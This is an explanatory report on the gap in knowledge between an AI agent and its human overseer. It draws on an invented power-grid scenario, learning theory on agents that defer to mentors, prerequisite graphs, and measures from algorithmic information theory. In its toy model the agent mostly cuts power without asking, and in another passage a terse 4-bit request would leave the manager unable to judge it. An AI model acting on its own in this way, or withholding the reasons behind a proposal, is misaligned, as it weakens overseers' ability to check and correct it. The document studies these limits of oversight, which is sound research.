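# Inferential distance between a capable AI agent and its human overseer

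## What inferential distance is, and how an agent that asks for approval meets it

Inferential distance is the number of concepts, pieces of evidence and premises a listener still needs before a conclusion makes sense to them. It depends on the speaker, the listener and the conclusion. Contributors to LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, illustrate it with the evidence for evolution. A physicist who had never heard of the theory would follow the case quickly, because physicists already know what counts as evidence and why simple explanations deserve weight. Someone with no scientific background would need to learn what evidence is before starting on the biology, and a short conversation would probably not be enough.

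The same problem arises when an AI agent reaches a conclusion or proposes an action, and a human overseer must approve, reject or choose the action. If the agent knows more about the task, the overseer cannot judge the proposal without first learning some of what the agent knows, even if the agent is honest.

### One step back where two are needed

The best-known account of the problem is about people. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007) starts from hunter-gatherer bands of at most 200 people who had no writing and all shared the same background knowledge. Someone who found a new oasis had to tell the others where it was, but not what an oasis is or why water is worth drinking. Speakers hardly ever had to explain a concept, and almost never two at once. Listeners could safely assume that anyone who made a claim without obvious support was a liar or an idiot,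 because nobody in the band had well-founded knowledge that the rest had never heard of.

Yudkowsky claims that people still have both habits in a world where a conclusion can be a hundred steps away from anything the audience already believes. When he sees an explanation fail, the explainer has usually gone back one step when two or more were needed. His example is a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. A physicist finds this a strong argument, but most other people find it only mildly interesting, and the biologist, who cannot see why it failed, decides that the audience is stupid. Yudkowsky's remedy is to start from what the audience already knows or accepts and support each new statement with something earlier in the explanation. He also warns that a speaker who hints at being a dozen steps ahead comes across as condescending.

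The evolutionary story is a conjecture, and Yudkowsky offers no measurements to support it. It also gives no direct reason to expect the same habit in an AI agent, which did not evolve in ancestral bands, though a system that learned to explain from human writing may have picked up the habit there. The practical rule about where to start does not depend on the evolutionary story.

One reader replied beneath the essay that refusing to believe a claim until someone has laid out every step is a sensible defence against being fooled, because a listener cannot distinguish true claims from false ones when both are many steps from what they already know. Another reader answered that a source with a perfect record deserves belief even without the steps. Both replies apply to overseers. An overseer who approves a proposal because of the agent's record, without checking the proposal itself, may be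 acting reasonably, but a good record is weakest as evidence when the situation is new.

### Three kinds of gap

The steps an overseer is missing differ in kind, which a simple count doesn't show. A conceptual gap is a missing idea that the overseer needs in order to understand the claim, and somebody has to teach it to them. An evidential gap is a missing observation, such as a meter reading that the overseer would understand immediately but has not seen. A premise gap is an assumption that the agent relies on but has not stated, and the overseer may understand it once they hear it and still reject it.

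In a discussion of the example in Yudkowsky's essay, one reader objected that a young-earth creationist can fully understand the case for evolution and still disagree, because the creationist starts from the premise that God creates things. Explaining more biology does not close this premise gap. The biologist has to state the assumption and debate it, or find an argument for evolution that avoids it.

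An inferential step is one new concept, fact or inference that the overseer can take in given what they already know. The order of the steps matters because many make sense only after others. Another commenter compared knowledge to the technology tree in a computer game. Teachers draw a similar structure, called a prerequisite graph, with an arrow from each item to those that depend on it.

### A power cut in ten minutes

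This example is invented, and its electrical engineering is simplified. An AI agent monitors a regional power grid. One evening it concludes that the utility should cut power to one district within ten minutes, or the whole region may go dark. The agent has no authority to open the breakers. The duty manager does, but she is not an engineer. The full argument for the cut contains ten items.

| Item | Does the manager have it? | Kind |
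|---|---|---|
| 1. Voltage | Yes | |
| 2. Current | Yes | |
| 3. Load, the power that customers draw | Yes | |
| 4. Line limits, the most current each line can safely carry | Yes | |
| 5. Reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing work for customers and which the grid needs to hold its voltage up | No | Concept |
| 6. Voltage sags as load rises | No | Concept |
| 7. Beyond some load no stable voltage exists | No | Concept |
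| 8. Tonight's readings are near that load | No | Observation |
| 9. The utility cannot count on its neighbour for help | No | Premise |
| 10. Cut the district now | No | Conclusion |

The manager's four items let her check only whether any line carries more current than its limit. Tonight none does, so what she knows gives her a reason to think the grid is fine. This leaves her worse off than if she knew nothing, because a grid can lose its voltage while every line stays within its limit, and she would need items 5 to 7 to see how.

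Suppose the agent opens with "Load is close to the point of voltage collapse." To an engineer, that is nearly the whole argument. The manager hears item 8 without the three concepts it depends on, and the one display she can read contradicts it. On Yudkowsky's account, she will now suspect the speaker, and given what she knows, she would be right to. An agent that begins at item 5 has a better chance, but its first few minutes will not sound urgent. Ten minutes for six items is 100 seconds each, which leaves no time for the decision.

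Item 9 differs from the others because the manager can understand it without being taught anything, and she may know more about it than the agent does. She may have spoken to the neighbouring control room an hour ago, for example. If the neighbour can send power after all, the case for an immediate cut may fail even though items 5 to 8 are true. She can correct the mistake only if the agent states the assumption, and an agent that treats it as background may never do so.

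### How a cautious agent decides to ask

The grid agent asks because it has no authority to act. Theorists have also studied agents that could act alone and must judge for themselves when to hand a decision over. The clearest formal treatment for this report is *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter (2020). It describes an idealised agent that learns from rewards and can call on a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. When the agent makes a deference query, the mentor chooses the action in its place. At each time step $t$ the agent works as follows.

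1. It holds a countable collection of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how the environment responds to actions. It gives each one a probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule on the history $h_{<t}$, the record of every action, observation and reward so far.
2. It takes the most probable world-models from the top until their total probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, say 0.95. Call this set $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$.
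3. For every policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) it finds the world-model $\nu$ in the set under which that policy does worst. It then prefers the policy whose worst case is best. With $V_\nu^\pi$ for the expected future reward, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent's pessimistic value is

$$Y_t = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}).$$

4. It also holds a collection of hypotheses about how the mentor chooses. It draws one mentor-model and one world-model at random, according to their current probabilities, and computes $X_t$, the value of letting that mentor act in that world.
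5. It draws a positive random number $Z_t$, for example uniformly between 0 and 2, and defers to the mentor if

$$X_t > Y_t + Z_t \quad \text{or} \quad Y_t = 0.$$

Because of the noise $Z_t$, the agent becomes more likely to ask as the mentor's possible gain over the agent's own worst-case plan grows. The second condition applies when every plan available to the agent has a worst case of zero.

A toy example for the grid, again with invented numbers, illustrates both conditions. The agent has only two options and three world-models.

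| World-model | Probability | Value of cutting | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Voltage collapses unless the utility cuts the district | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B. The neighbour sends help in time | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C. The grid would hold, but cutting sets off a failure nobody has seen | 0.05 | 0 | 0.9 |

With $\beta = 0.9$ the agent considers A and B. Cutting has a worst case of 0.5 and waiting a worst case of 0, so $Y_t = 0.5$ and the agent favours cutting. Suppose it is sure that the manager, left to herself, would wait. If it draws A, then $X_t = 0$ and it does not ask. If it draws B or C, then $X_t = 0.9$, and it asks only if the noise is below 0.4, which happens one time in five. The chance of a query is therefore $0.35 \times 0.2$, or 7%. Otherwise the agent cuts the power without asking.

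If $\beta$ rises to 0.97, model C enters the set, so cutting also has a worst case of 0. Then $Y_t = 0$, and the agent is certain to ask.

### What the theory guarantees

Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of a query tends to 0 over time, and that in the limit the value of the agent's own pessimistic policy is at least as high as the mentor's. Both results hold with probability 1 if the true environment is among the agent's world-models and the mentor's actual policy is among its mentor-models. Intuitively, every world-model either comes to match the true environment in predicting what happens next or loses its probability, so the occasions on which the mentor might do much better eventually stop. They give no finite bound on how long this takes, and computing the agent's beliefs is intractable in general. In a 2020 forum post with the same title as the paper, Cohen adds that a more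 pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting.

Their safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event $E$ that is simple enough to compute from the history, the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the probability the agent gave the true environment at the outset and $c_E$ is a constant that depends on the event. The proof uses a spoiler, a world-model identical to the true one until $E$ happens, after which every reward is zero. No observation made before $E$ can count against the spoiler more than it counts against the truth. With $\beta$ close enough to 1 the spoiler therefore stays in the set, any plan that triggers $E$ has a worst case of zero, and the agent either does something else or asks. Model C above is a crude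 spoiler for the event "a district loses power on purpose". The designers never have to describe the bad event, which is the attraction of the result.

The theorem leaves one exception, and it is the mentor. An unprecedented event may still happen because the mentor chose it.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) drop the Bayesian machinery and ask how many queries safety requires. In each round, the agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs over all $T$ rounds is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent never sees the payoffs. Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe over all rounds minus the agent's.

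The paper's first theorem shows that if the number of queries grows more slowly than $T$, regret tends to 1 in the worst case, meaning that the mentor would certainly have avoided catastrophe and the agent almost certainly causes it. The proof divides the range of inputs into many sections and makes the right action in each independent of the others, so the mentor's answer in one section doesn't help in any other. Most sections never get a query, so the agent has to guess there. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk of catastrophe, but over enough rounds these risks compound until the chance of survival is almost zero.

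The positive theorem needs two more assumptions. The mentor's policy must come from a class that is learnable in the standard sense of learning theory, and the mentor's action for one input must be nearly as good for similar inputs (local generalization). Then both the regret and the rate of queries go to 0. The algorithm follows an ordinary learner's guess unless the current input is far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the guessed action, in which case it asks the mentor.

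Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some moves cannot be undone. Over $T$ steps, total regret and total queries both grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. They acknowledge that for large $n$ this is barely slower than linear growth. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, a million steps with $n = 1$ gives about 32,000 queries, and with $n = 10$ about 530,000, more than one for every two steps. They also assume that the agent can perfectly recognise an unfamiliar situation, which remains an open problem.

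### A mentor who has already read everything

In Cohen and Hutter's definitions, the mentor's policy takes the whole history $h_{<t}$ as its input, so when the agent defers, the mentor responds to everything the agent has observed, immediately and without penalty. Plaut and his co-authors model the mentor as a fixed map from the current situation to an action, which also assumes that the mentor understands the situation. None of these procedures includes a step in which the agent explains anything.

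The theorems do not require a well-informed mentor. They hold even for a person who ignores most of the history, since that person still has a policy, but their guarantees are then weaker. "At least as good as the mentor" is a modest standard if the mentor is a duty manager with four items out of ten. The toy example with $\beta = 0.97$ is worse. There the agent defers because every option has a worst case of zero, and this condition ignores what the mentor is likely to do. The agent therefore leaves the decision to a manager it is sure will wait, even though its own leading hypothesis, at 65%, is that waiting brings the grid down.

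The human's task in the theory also differs from the one in the grid example, because a mentor chooses their own action, whereas the duty manager has to judge the agent's. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor who watches an agent and steps in when necessary may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to critical failure. The same mentor might be trusted never to cause that failure themselves, because the sequence is too complicated for them to find by chance. Approval depends on recognising such sequences. Letting the manager choose the action avoids this problem only if her usual choices are safe, and tonight her usual choice is to wait.

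Later work in the same line still relies on an informed mentor. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that gives control back to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes optimisation risky, and proves that the agent's own optimising policy will not trigger any given simple event until a mentor has. The guarantee still makes an exception for events a mentor has triggered, so it still requires a trustworthy mentor.

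The other omission is the burden that questions place on the mentor. Cohen and Hutter subtract nothing from the agent's reward when it asks. Plaut and his co-authors limit the number of queries, but they count a query that takes the mentor two seconds the same as one that takes an afternoon. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) concede that a capable mentor can be costly or impractical at scale, and study an agent that has no mentor and may abstain instead. That works where doing nothing is harmless, but on the grid, abstaining means leaving the district connected, which is how the blackout starts in world-model A.

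## Counting missing steps with prerequisite graphs

The theorems on cautious agents limit how often an agent asks, but don't account for how much explaining each question takes. Measuring that means counting what the overseer is missing. Acton (2017) attempts this informally in *An intuitive explanation of inferential distance*, published on his website. He draws a person's beliefs as nodes in a network, with each belief resting on others. In his example, convincing someone that apples grow on trees takes two steps if they have never heard of trees. Acton suggests counting either the missing nodes or the rounds of a "double crux" conversation, in which two people trace a disagreement back to its source.

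Neither measure specifies how much one node should contain or how to find out which nodes a listener has. Education researchers had a more exact approach long before. Doignon and Falmagne (2015), in *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces*, survey knowledge space theory, which they began in 1985 because they thought a single test score was far too coarse a description of what a student knows.

### Items, states and learning paths

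The theory starts with a domain, the full list of items to master in a subject. In algebra, an item is a type of problem, such as solving a quadratic equation with integer coefficients. A person's knowledge state is the set of items they have mastered. Most sets of items are not possible states, because some items are prerequisites for others. For example, a student who can solve a compound inequality can almost certainly solve a one-step equation.

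The surmise relation records these dependencies. The notation $q \precsim r$ means that every possible state that contains $r$ also contains $q$. A teacher who sees a student manage $r$ can surmise that the student has mastered $q$. A prerequisite graph shows this relation with arrows, omitting any arrow implied by the others.

Doignon and Falmagne place two conditions on the possible states. If one state contains another, a learner can get from the smaller to the larger by mastering one item at a time. If a learner is ready for an item, anyone who knows everything that learner knows and more is also ready for it.

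These conditions imply closure under union, meaning that if two people are in possible states, their combined items also form a possible state. A beginner could master the second person's items one at a time in some order. The first person can learn them in the same order, because at each step someone who knew only the earlier items could learn the next one. An order like this, which passes only through possible states, is a learning path.

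The outer fringe of a state is the set of items a person is ready to learn next. One of Doignon and Falmagne's examples has ten algebra items and 34 possible states. A student in one of those states can add integers, find equivalent fractions, multiply a decimal by a whole number, plot a point, and graph integer functions. The outer fringe of this state has three items: simplifying quotients with exponents, multiplying two binomials, and graphing a line from its equation.

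### The distance to a conclusion

With these ideas, inferential distance can be defined as the number of a conclusion's prerequisites, including the conclusion itself, that are missing from the overseer's state. Researchers who study AI tutors use the same quantity. In *SHAPE* (2026), a student's gap for a question is the set of required concepts the student has not mastered, and a direct answer is appropriate only when that set is empty.

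Sometimes there is more than one way to reach a conclusion, and then the distance is the length of the shortest. For a state $K$ and a conclusion $q$,

$$d(K,q) = \min_{A} |A \setminus K|,$$

where $A$ ranges over the smallest possible states that contain $q$, in the sense that no smaller state inside $A$ contains it. This many steps are enough, because the union of $K$ and $A$ is a possible state and the learner can reach it one item at a time. Fewer steps would not do, because every state that contains $q$ also contains at least one such $A$.

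Two routes lead to the item "graphing a line", one through graphing integer functions and the other through exponents and binomials. If the student above could not graph integer functions, the first route would take two steps and the second three, so the distance would be two.

### Six steps to the power cut

In the grid example, the duty manager has items 1 to 4. The other six depend on one another as follows.

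| Missing item | Missing items it depends on | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Reactive power | None | 1 |
| 9. The utility cannot count on its neighbour | None | 1 |
| 6. Voltage sags as load rises | 5 | 2 |
| 7. Beyond some load no stable voltage exists | 6 | 3 |
| 8. Tonight's readings are near that load | 7 | 4 |
| 10. Cut the district now | 8 and 9 | 5 |

The distance is six. The layers come from *A practical perspective on knowledge space theory*, which Uzun and Doble wrote in 2021 with two colleagues at the company behind ALEKS, a tutoring system based on the theory. Layer 1 contains the missing items that depend on no other missing item, layer 2 contains those the learner can reach after learning layer 1, and so on. The conclusion is in layer 5 because the longest chain leading to it has five items (5, 6, 7, 8 and 10).

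The total matters if the manager has to follow the whole argument herself, because she must take in all six items, whatever the order. If she has help, the longest chain sets the minimum time. Her deputy could phone the neighbouring control room about item 9 while the agent teaches her item 5. At 100 seconds an item, this cuts the time from 600 seconds to 500, and a second deputy would not reduce it further. A conclusion that rests on five separate meter readings also has a total of six, but its longest chain is only two, because five colleagues could check all the readings at once.

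The graph also shows which orders the agent can choose from. Items 5 to 8 have a fixed sequence, while item 9 can go anywhere before the conclusion, which makes five learning paths of six steps each. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the neighbour can help after all, and that the manager would know if so. If the agent starts with item 9, it stops after one step in those cases, and the average is $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 6 = 4.5$ steps. If it leaves item 9 until just before the conclusion, the average is 5.7. The prerequisite graph does not include these probabilities, so it cannot show that the first order is better.

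An agent could also use the graph to check a message before sending it. *Evaluating and Improving Pedagogical Fit in LLM-Based AI Tutors* (2026) uses a similar graph of 85 Python concepts, in which list comprehensions, for example, require both lists and for-loops. Software can use it to detect when an AI tutor's answer includes concepts the student has not reached. The same check would flag "Load is close to the point of voltage collapse" for jumping to layer 4.

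### Building a real graph

Real structures are much larger. Doignon and Falmagne give a set of 37 algebra items with 4,615 possible states. Of these, 217 contain exactly 25 items, and an ordinary test would presumably give students in all 217 states the same mark, even though they lack different items. ALEKS's College Placement course has 314 items and about $10^{23}$ possible states, a tiny fraction of the roughly $10^{94}$ subsets of those items but still far too many to list. The placement test estimates a student's state with at most 30 questions.

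The traditional way to build such a structure is to ask expert teachers whether a student who has just failed every item in a set is practically certain to fail a particular other item. For ten items there are 5,110 such queries, although the procedure can infer many answers from earlier ones. Experts answer well when the set contains a single item but less reliably when it is larger, so the ALEKS team used student data for sets of two. If students who failed both items also failed the third often enough, the team recorded a dependency. Doignon and Falmagne report that for domains of several hundred items this removed 99% of the false states that the single-item queries had left.

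A control room has no records of thousands of duty managers, so its graph would have to rely on single-item queries. These cannot express "you need either this or that", and the resulting errors would undercount the missing steps. In the algebra example, everyone who can graph a line can plot points, but some learned to graph a line without graphing integer functions. A graph built from single-item queries would therefore not list integer functions as a prerequisite, and would put the student who lacks that skill one step from graphing a line instead of two.

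Experts also disagree about which items depend on which. In *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025), four annotators judged whether the first concept in each of 973 pairs was essential to the second. They agreed unanimously on only 22% of the pairs. Discussion sessions then produced an agreed answer for every pair, and the original judgements matched those answers 69% of the time. That is barely better than the 66% an annotator would have scored by always answering "not required".

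Language models now do much of this work, and the results look reasonable to people who inspect them. In *Incorporating Cognitive Load and Knowledge Transfer for Multi-Domain Knowledge Tracing* (2026), twenty experts rated graphs from several models on whether the links made educational sense and the structure was coherent. GPT-5 scored highest, and larger models generally did better. *Capture-Calibrate-Coach* (2026) compared extracted prerequisites with three experts' annotations and concluded that language models can build such graphs reliably, including one with 211 concepts and 226 links.

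Ratings of this kind provide little information about the links a model has left out, and there are signs that it leaves out many. *A Multi-Source Framework for Relational Validation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with ten graphs drawn from expert-curated encyclopedias. The models' links were often correct but far fewer than those in the expert version. These links connected encyclopedia topics and were not always prerequisites. The method used to build a graph can also leave out links. *Detecting Knowledge Gaps from Conversational AI Interactions Using Curriculum Prerequisite Graphs* (2026) describes a course graph built with GPT-4 that excludes every link the model was unsure about. The graph has 54 topics and 47 links, so it must have at least seven unconnected pieces.

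Leaving out a link can only shorten a distance or leave it unchanged, so an agent that relies on a prerequisite graph with missing links would tend to think the overseer is closer than she is. Yudkowsky attributes the same mistake to human explainers.

### How well the predictions hold

The best evidence for the theory comes from ALEKS, which several million students use each year. The people reporting it have a stake in the system, since Falmagne founded the company. Doignon and Falmagne report that when students in elementary school mathematics chose an item from their outer fringe, the median success rate across items was 93%, based on nearly two million attempts. Uzun and Doble give later figures of 81% for sixth-grade mathematics, 84% for a first algebra course and 94% for college algebra. Students left most of the remaining attempts unfinished, and clear failures made up only 1.5% to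 4%.

These figures show that students can usually learn the items classified as ready. They don't show that students would have failed at the others, because ALEKS offers only items in the outer fringe. Some indirect evidence comes from an unscored question that ALEKS adds to each assessment. In about 2.8 million placement tests, students answered this question correctly 84% of the time if the system had placed the item in their state, and 10% of the time if it had placed the item outside.

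### Where the model strains

The theory treats each item as either mastered or not. In its basic probabilistic version, students who have mastered an item get it wrong only through slips, and those who haven't get it right only through lucky guesses, both at fixed rates for each item. In the placement tests, however, Uzun and Doble found that the share of correct answers varied with an item's distance from the edge of the student's state. It was close to zero for items many layers outside the state, about 27% in the nearest outer layer, about 70% in the nearest inner layer, and higher further inside. Errors in the graph may explain part of this variation.

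People also forget what they have mastered. Students later answered about 60% of questions correctly on items they had learned in ALEKS but had not built on, and much of the drop came within the first few days. They answered about 80% correctly on items with several layers of other knowledge built on them. Reactive power is an item of the first kind for a manager who heard about it in a briefing last year and has not used it since.

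One reply is to assign a probability to each possible state of the overseer's knowledge instead of assuming a single state. Suppose the agent gives a 60% chance that the manager has only her four items, 30% that she also knows about reactive power, and 10% that she has items 5 to 7 as well. The distances are six, five and three, so the expected distance is 5.4. However, the average does not show that, in the most likely case, she will be unable to follow an agent that skips item 5 to save time.

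Another objection is that a graph fixes the order of learning, while people reach the same idea by different routes. Early versions of ALEKS used a fixed order, and *Learning Sequences* (2008) presents methods for structures that allow several routes. An agent might use a different route to teach item 7, describing a past blackout in which every line stayed within its limit instead of starting from reactive power. One new item then replaces two, and the distance falls from six to five, but the manager learns that voltage collapse happens without learning why it does. The layers are less useful here because they reflect only the prerequisites that all routes share.

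A state is also only a set of items, so it doesn't show how a person connects them. Two managers may both know that voltage sags as load rises and that a neighbour can send power, but only one may see that the second fact is relevant to the first. Skill-based versions of the theory address part of this by listing the underlying skills that are enough to solve each item, so two people who solve the same problems in different ways can be recorded as having different skills. But an assessment can tell them apart only if some item requires a skill that one of them lacks. In practice the designer has to add the connection as a separate item, which makes the graph larger and the distance longer.

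Wrong beliefs are harder to fit into the theory, which assumes that knowing more never makes it harder to learn something new. Its learning paths only add items. But in the control room, the manager doubts the warning because of what she knows about line limits. Acton distinguishes between adding a belief that conflicts with nothing and displacing one that the listener already holds, and he notes that adding is often much easier. The count of six includes only additions, so it is a lower bound if the manager must also give up the idea that a grid is safe whenever its lines are within their limits.

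The count also depends on who drew the graph. An engineer might split reactive power into three items, which would raise the distance to eight without changing anything about the manager. ALEKS offers a rough check on the size of a step, which is how often people who are supposed to be ready for it succeed. Among the 500 most used items in the first algebra course, 14 had a success rate below 60%. Uzun and Doble suggest that such items may be in the wrong place in the graph or have a poor explanation. Another possibility is that the item contains several steps.

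The engineer's categories may also miss things the manager knows. She may have noticed for years that the lights in one district dim when the steelworks starts up. This is item 6 in other words, but a test worded in terms of voltage and load would mark it as missing. The agent's own knowledge may not fit the engineer's graph either. *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) applies knowledge space theory to language models to test whether their mastery follows prerequisite order. If the agent's mastery doesn't, the agent cannot assume that the manager could follow the steps by which it reached a conclusion. For some conclusions, her graph may contain no path at all, so the missing steps cannot be counted.

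## Counting missing information in bits

Algorithmic information theory, which began in the 1960s, measures a gap by the length in bits of the shortest message that would close it. Unlike a count of missing steps, this length doesn't depend on how someone has divided the subject into items.

### The shortest message

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer (one that can run any program) print $x$ and stop. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the example of sending someone the first ten billion digits of π. The digits look random, so a code based on their frequencies needs about 40 billion bits. The sender can instead transmit a one-line formula for π and let the receiver's computer work out the digits.

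The conditional form takes into account what the receiver already has:

$$K(x \mid y) = \min\{|p| : U(p,y) = x\}.$$

Here $p$ is a program, $|p|$ is its length, $U$ is the universal computer, and $y$ is extra information that the program can use. This is the conditional description length of $x$ given $y$. For an overseer, $y$ is everything she knows and $x$ is whatever the agent has to convey. The value is close to zero if she already knows $x$, and about $K(x)$ if nothing she knows helps.

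The value depends on the choice of computer, but only up to a point. Suppose the shortest program for $x$ is written in LISP. Someone with a Python machine can run it by putting a LISP interpreter, written in Python, in front of it, and the interpreter has the same length whatever program follows. So for any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that

$$|K_U(x \mid y) - K_V(x \mid y)| \le c \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

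This is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Chaitin and Kolmogorov found independently, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008).

The constant $c$ hardly matters for ten billion digits of π, but it can be as long as an interpreter, which may be longer than anything an agent could explain in ten minutes. Markus Müller tried to remove the constant by weighting computers by how easily others can imitate them. He proved that no such weighting exists for the set of all computers, according to his abstract in Bédard's notes. Comparing two gaps is therefore safe only if they differ by much more than $c$.

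### Estimates from above

No program can compute $K(x)$ for every $x$. If one could, another program could go through the strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is more than $B$ bits. This second program needs some fixed instructions and about $2\log_2 B$ bits to specify $B$. If the instructions take 1,000 bits and $B$ is 2,000, the whole program is about 1,023 bits long. But it prints a string that no program of 2,000 bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. The conditional form is uncomputable too, as *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines* (2019) points out.

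Upper estimates are easy to get, because any message that works shows that the gap is no larger than its length. Bennett, Gács and colleagues (2010), in *Information Distance*, prove a general result of this kind. Suppose a computable rule assigns a length $f(x,y)$ to every $x$, and for each $y$ the sum of $2^{-f(x,y)}$ over all $x$ is at most 1. Then $K(x \mid y)$ is at most $f(x,y)$ plus a constant. A compression program that works from left to right provides such a length, namely the amount by which its output grows when someone appends $x$ to $y$. So does a language model. If a model with $y$ in its context gives the text $x$ a probability of $P(x \mid y)$, then

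$$K(x \mid y) \le \log_2 \frac{1}{P(x \mid y)} + c.$$

The model predicts a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the logarithm is a sum over the tokens. A token with probability 1/2 adds one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,024 adds ten.

This estimate can lead an agent to underestimate how much information its overseer lacks. The constant $c$ covers the length of the estimating program, which for a large language model includes billions of bits of weights. The model learned a good deal of electrical engineering in training, so it may give a paragraph about reactive power a high probability even if its context describes a manager who has never heard of the idea. The sum is then too small.

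### "Cut district 4" is four bits

A single number would also not show what the bits are for. In the grid example, suppose the utility has eight districts, and before the agent speaks the manager gives a probability of 1/2 to waiting and 1/16 to cutting each district. The conclusion "cut district 4" then takes $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. Suppose the explanation takes 300 words to teach the three concepts and 50 words to report the readings and the assumption about the neighbour. At an invented rate of six bits a word, that is 1,800 bits for the concepts and 300 bits for the rest.

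| What the agent conveys | What the manager already has | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion alone | Items 1 to 4 | 4 |
| The concepts (items 5 to 7) | Items 1 to 4 | 1,800 |
| The reasons (items 8 and 9) | Items 1 to 7 | 300 |
| The conclusion | Items 1 to 9 | Close to 0 |

The last three rows add up because of a chain rule, which *Algorithmic Statistics* gives in its conditional form. If $g$ is the concepts, $r$ the reasons and $q$ the conclusion, then up to terms that grow only logarithmically,

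$$K(g,r,q \mid y) = K(g \mid y) + K(r \mid g,y) + K(q \mid r,g,y).$$

An engineer on the same shift would need only the 300 bits. The manager needs 2,100 bits to follow the argument, but only 4 to learn what the agent wants her to do. An agent that minimised the length of its messages would send only those 4 bits, and she would have no basis for judging the request.

The table also treats the text of an explanation as if it were understanding. The theory only requires the receiver to reproduce $x$, and the manager could immediately repeat "load is close to the point of voltage collapse" without knowing what it means. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* quotes a passage in which Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, acknowledged that messages often have meaning but defined communication as reproducing the message. One way around this is to let $x$ be the correct answers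 to a list of questions, such as whether the voltage would hold if load rose by another 5%. To give those answers, the manager needs either the concept or a full list of answers, and if the list is long enough, the concept is shorter to describe.

Counting bits still does not capture premise gaps. The sentence "The utility cannot count on its neighbour" takes the same number of bits whether the manager accepts it or knows it to be false.

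### Information distance hides the direction

Bennett and his co-authors wanted one number for how far apart two objects are. They define the information distance between $x$ and $y$ as the length of the shortest program that computes $x$ from $y$ and also $y$ from $x$. One might expect the sum of the two conditional complexities, but they prove that, up to a logarithmic term, the distance is

$$\max\{K(x \mid y),\, K(y \mid x)\}.$$

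The reason is that the longer program can always contain the information in the shorter one. For example, if $x$ and $y$ are unrelated random strings of the same length, a list of the positions where they differ turns either one into the other. *Precise Expression for the Algorithmic Information Distance* (Bauwens, 2020) shows that the formula is correct to within a constant for strings of equal length, provided the distance isn't very small.

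This distance is the same in both directions, but for oversight the direction matters. Suppose the agent has 50,000 bits of knowledge about the grid that the manager lacks, and she has 200 bits that the agent lacks. The information distance is about 50,000, and it would be the same if she were the expert. *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) explains why a measure of similarity should not use $K(y \mid x)$ alone. The empty string is easy to compute from any string, since a program can just delete everything, but a long random string is not similar to the empty string. Oversight has the same asymmetry, because the manager needs far more information to reach the agent's knowledge than the agent needs to reach hers.

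She needs only 2,100 of the 50,000 bits, the ones for this argument, to approve the cut. The agent may need just one of her 200 bits, which is whether the neighbour can send power tonight. That bit could overturn the conclusion, so a message's length is a poor guide to its importance.

### Short messages that take years to unpack

Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, and his colleagues stress that their result ignores computation time. Bennett had a separate measure for that, logical depth, which is roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from a description of nearly minimal length.

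In Bennett's *Complexity in the Universe*, a string of coin tosses contains as much information as a string of its length can, but it is shallow, because the quickest way to produce it is to copy it out. The second million digits of π look just as random. A small program can print them, but it must first compute and discard the first million. They may therefore be deep, although nobody has proved that no small program can print them quickly.

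Bennett gives an exact definition of depth in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012). An object is $d$-deep with $s$ bits of significance if every program that produces it in less than time $d$ is at least $s$ bits longer than it needs to be. Similarly, $y$ is deep relative to $x$ if every nearly shortest program that computes $y$ from $x$ is slow. An agent's conclusion can be only a few bits away from what the overseer knows and still be deep relative to it, so she would need a very long time to reach it.

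Mathematics has the clearest cases. *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* treats a set of axioms as a program that lists theorems, and the time before a theorem appears as the length of its proof. Given the axioms and the statement of a theorem, a short program can try every possible proof until one works, so the proof adds almost no bits, but the search may take longer than anyone can wait. In the control room, the agent could give the manager the equations for the grid and all of tonight's readings. The warning about the voltage follows from them, but she could not work it out before the deadline. Bennett (2013), in *Computation and Civilization*, calls this inscrutability, or "having information but not being able to take advantage of it".

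### Adding the running time

The usual repair is due to Leonid Levin, who added the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) gives the formula, which in its conditional form is

$$Kt(x \mid y) = \min_{p,\,t}\{\,|p| + \lceil \log_2 t \rceil : U(p,y) \text{ outputs } x \text{ in at most } t \text{ steps}\,\}.$$

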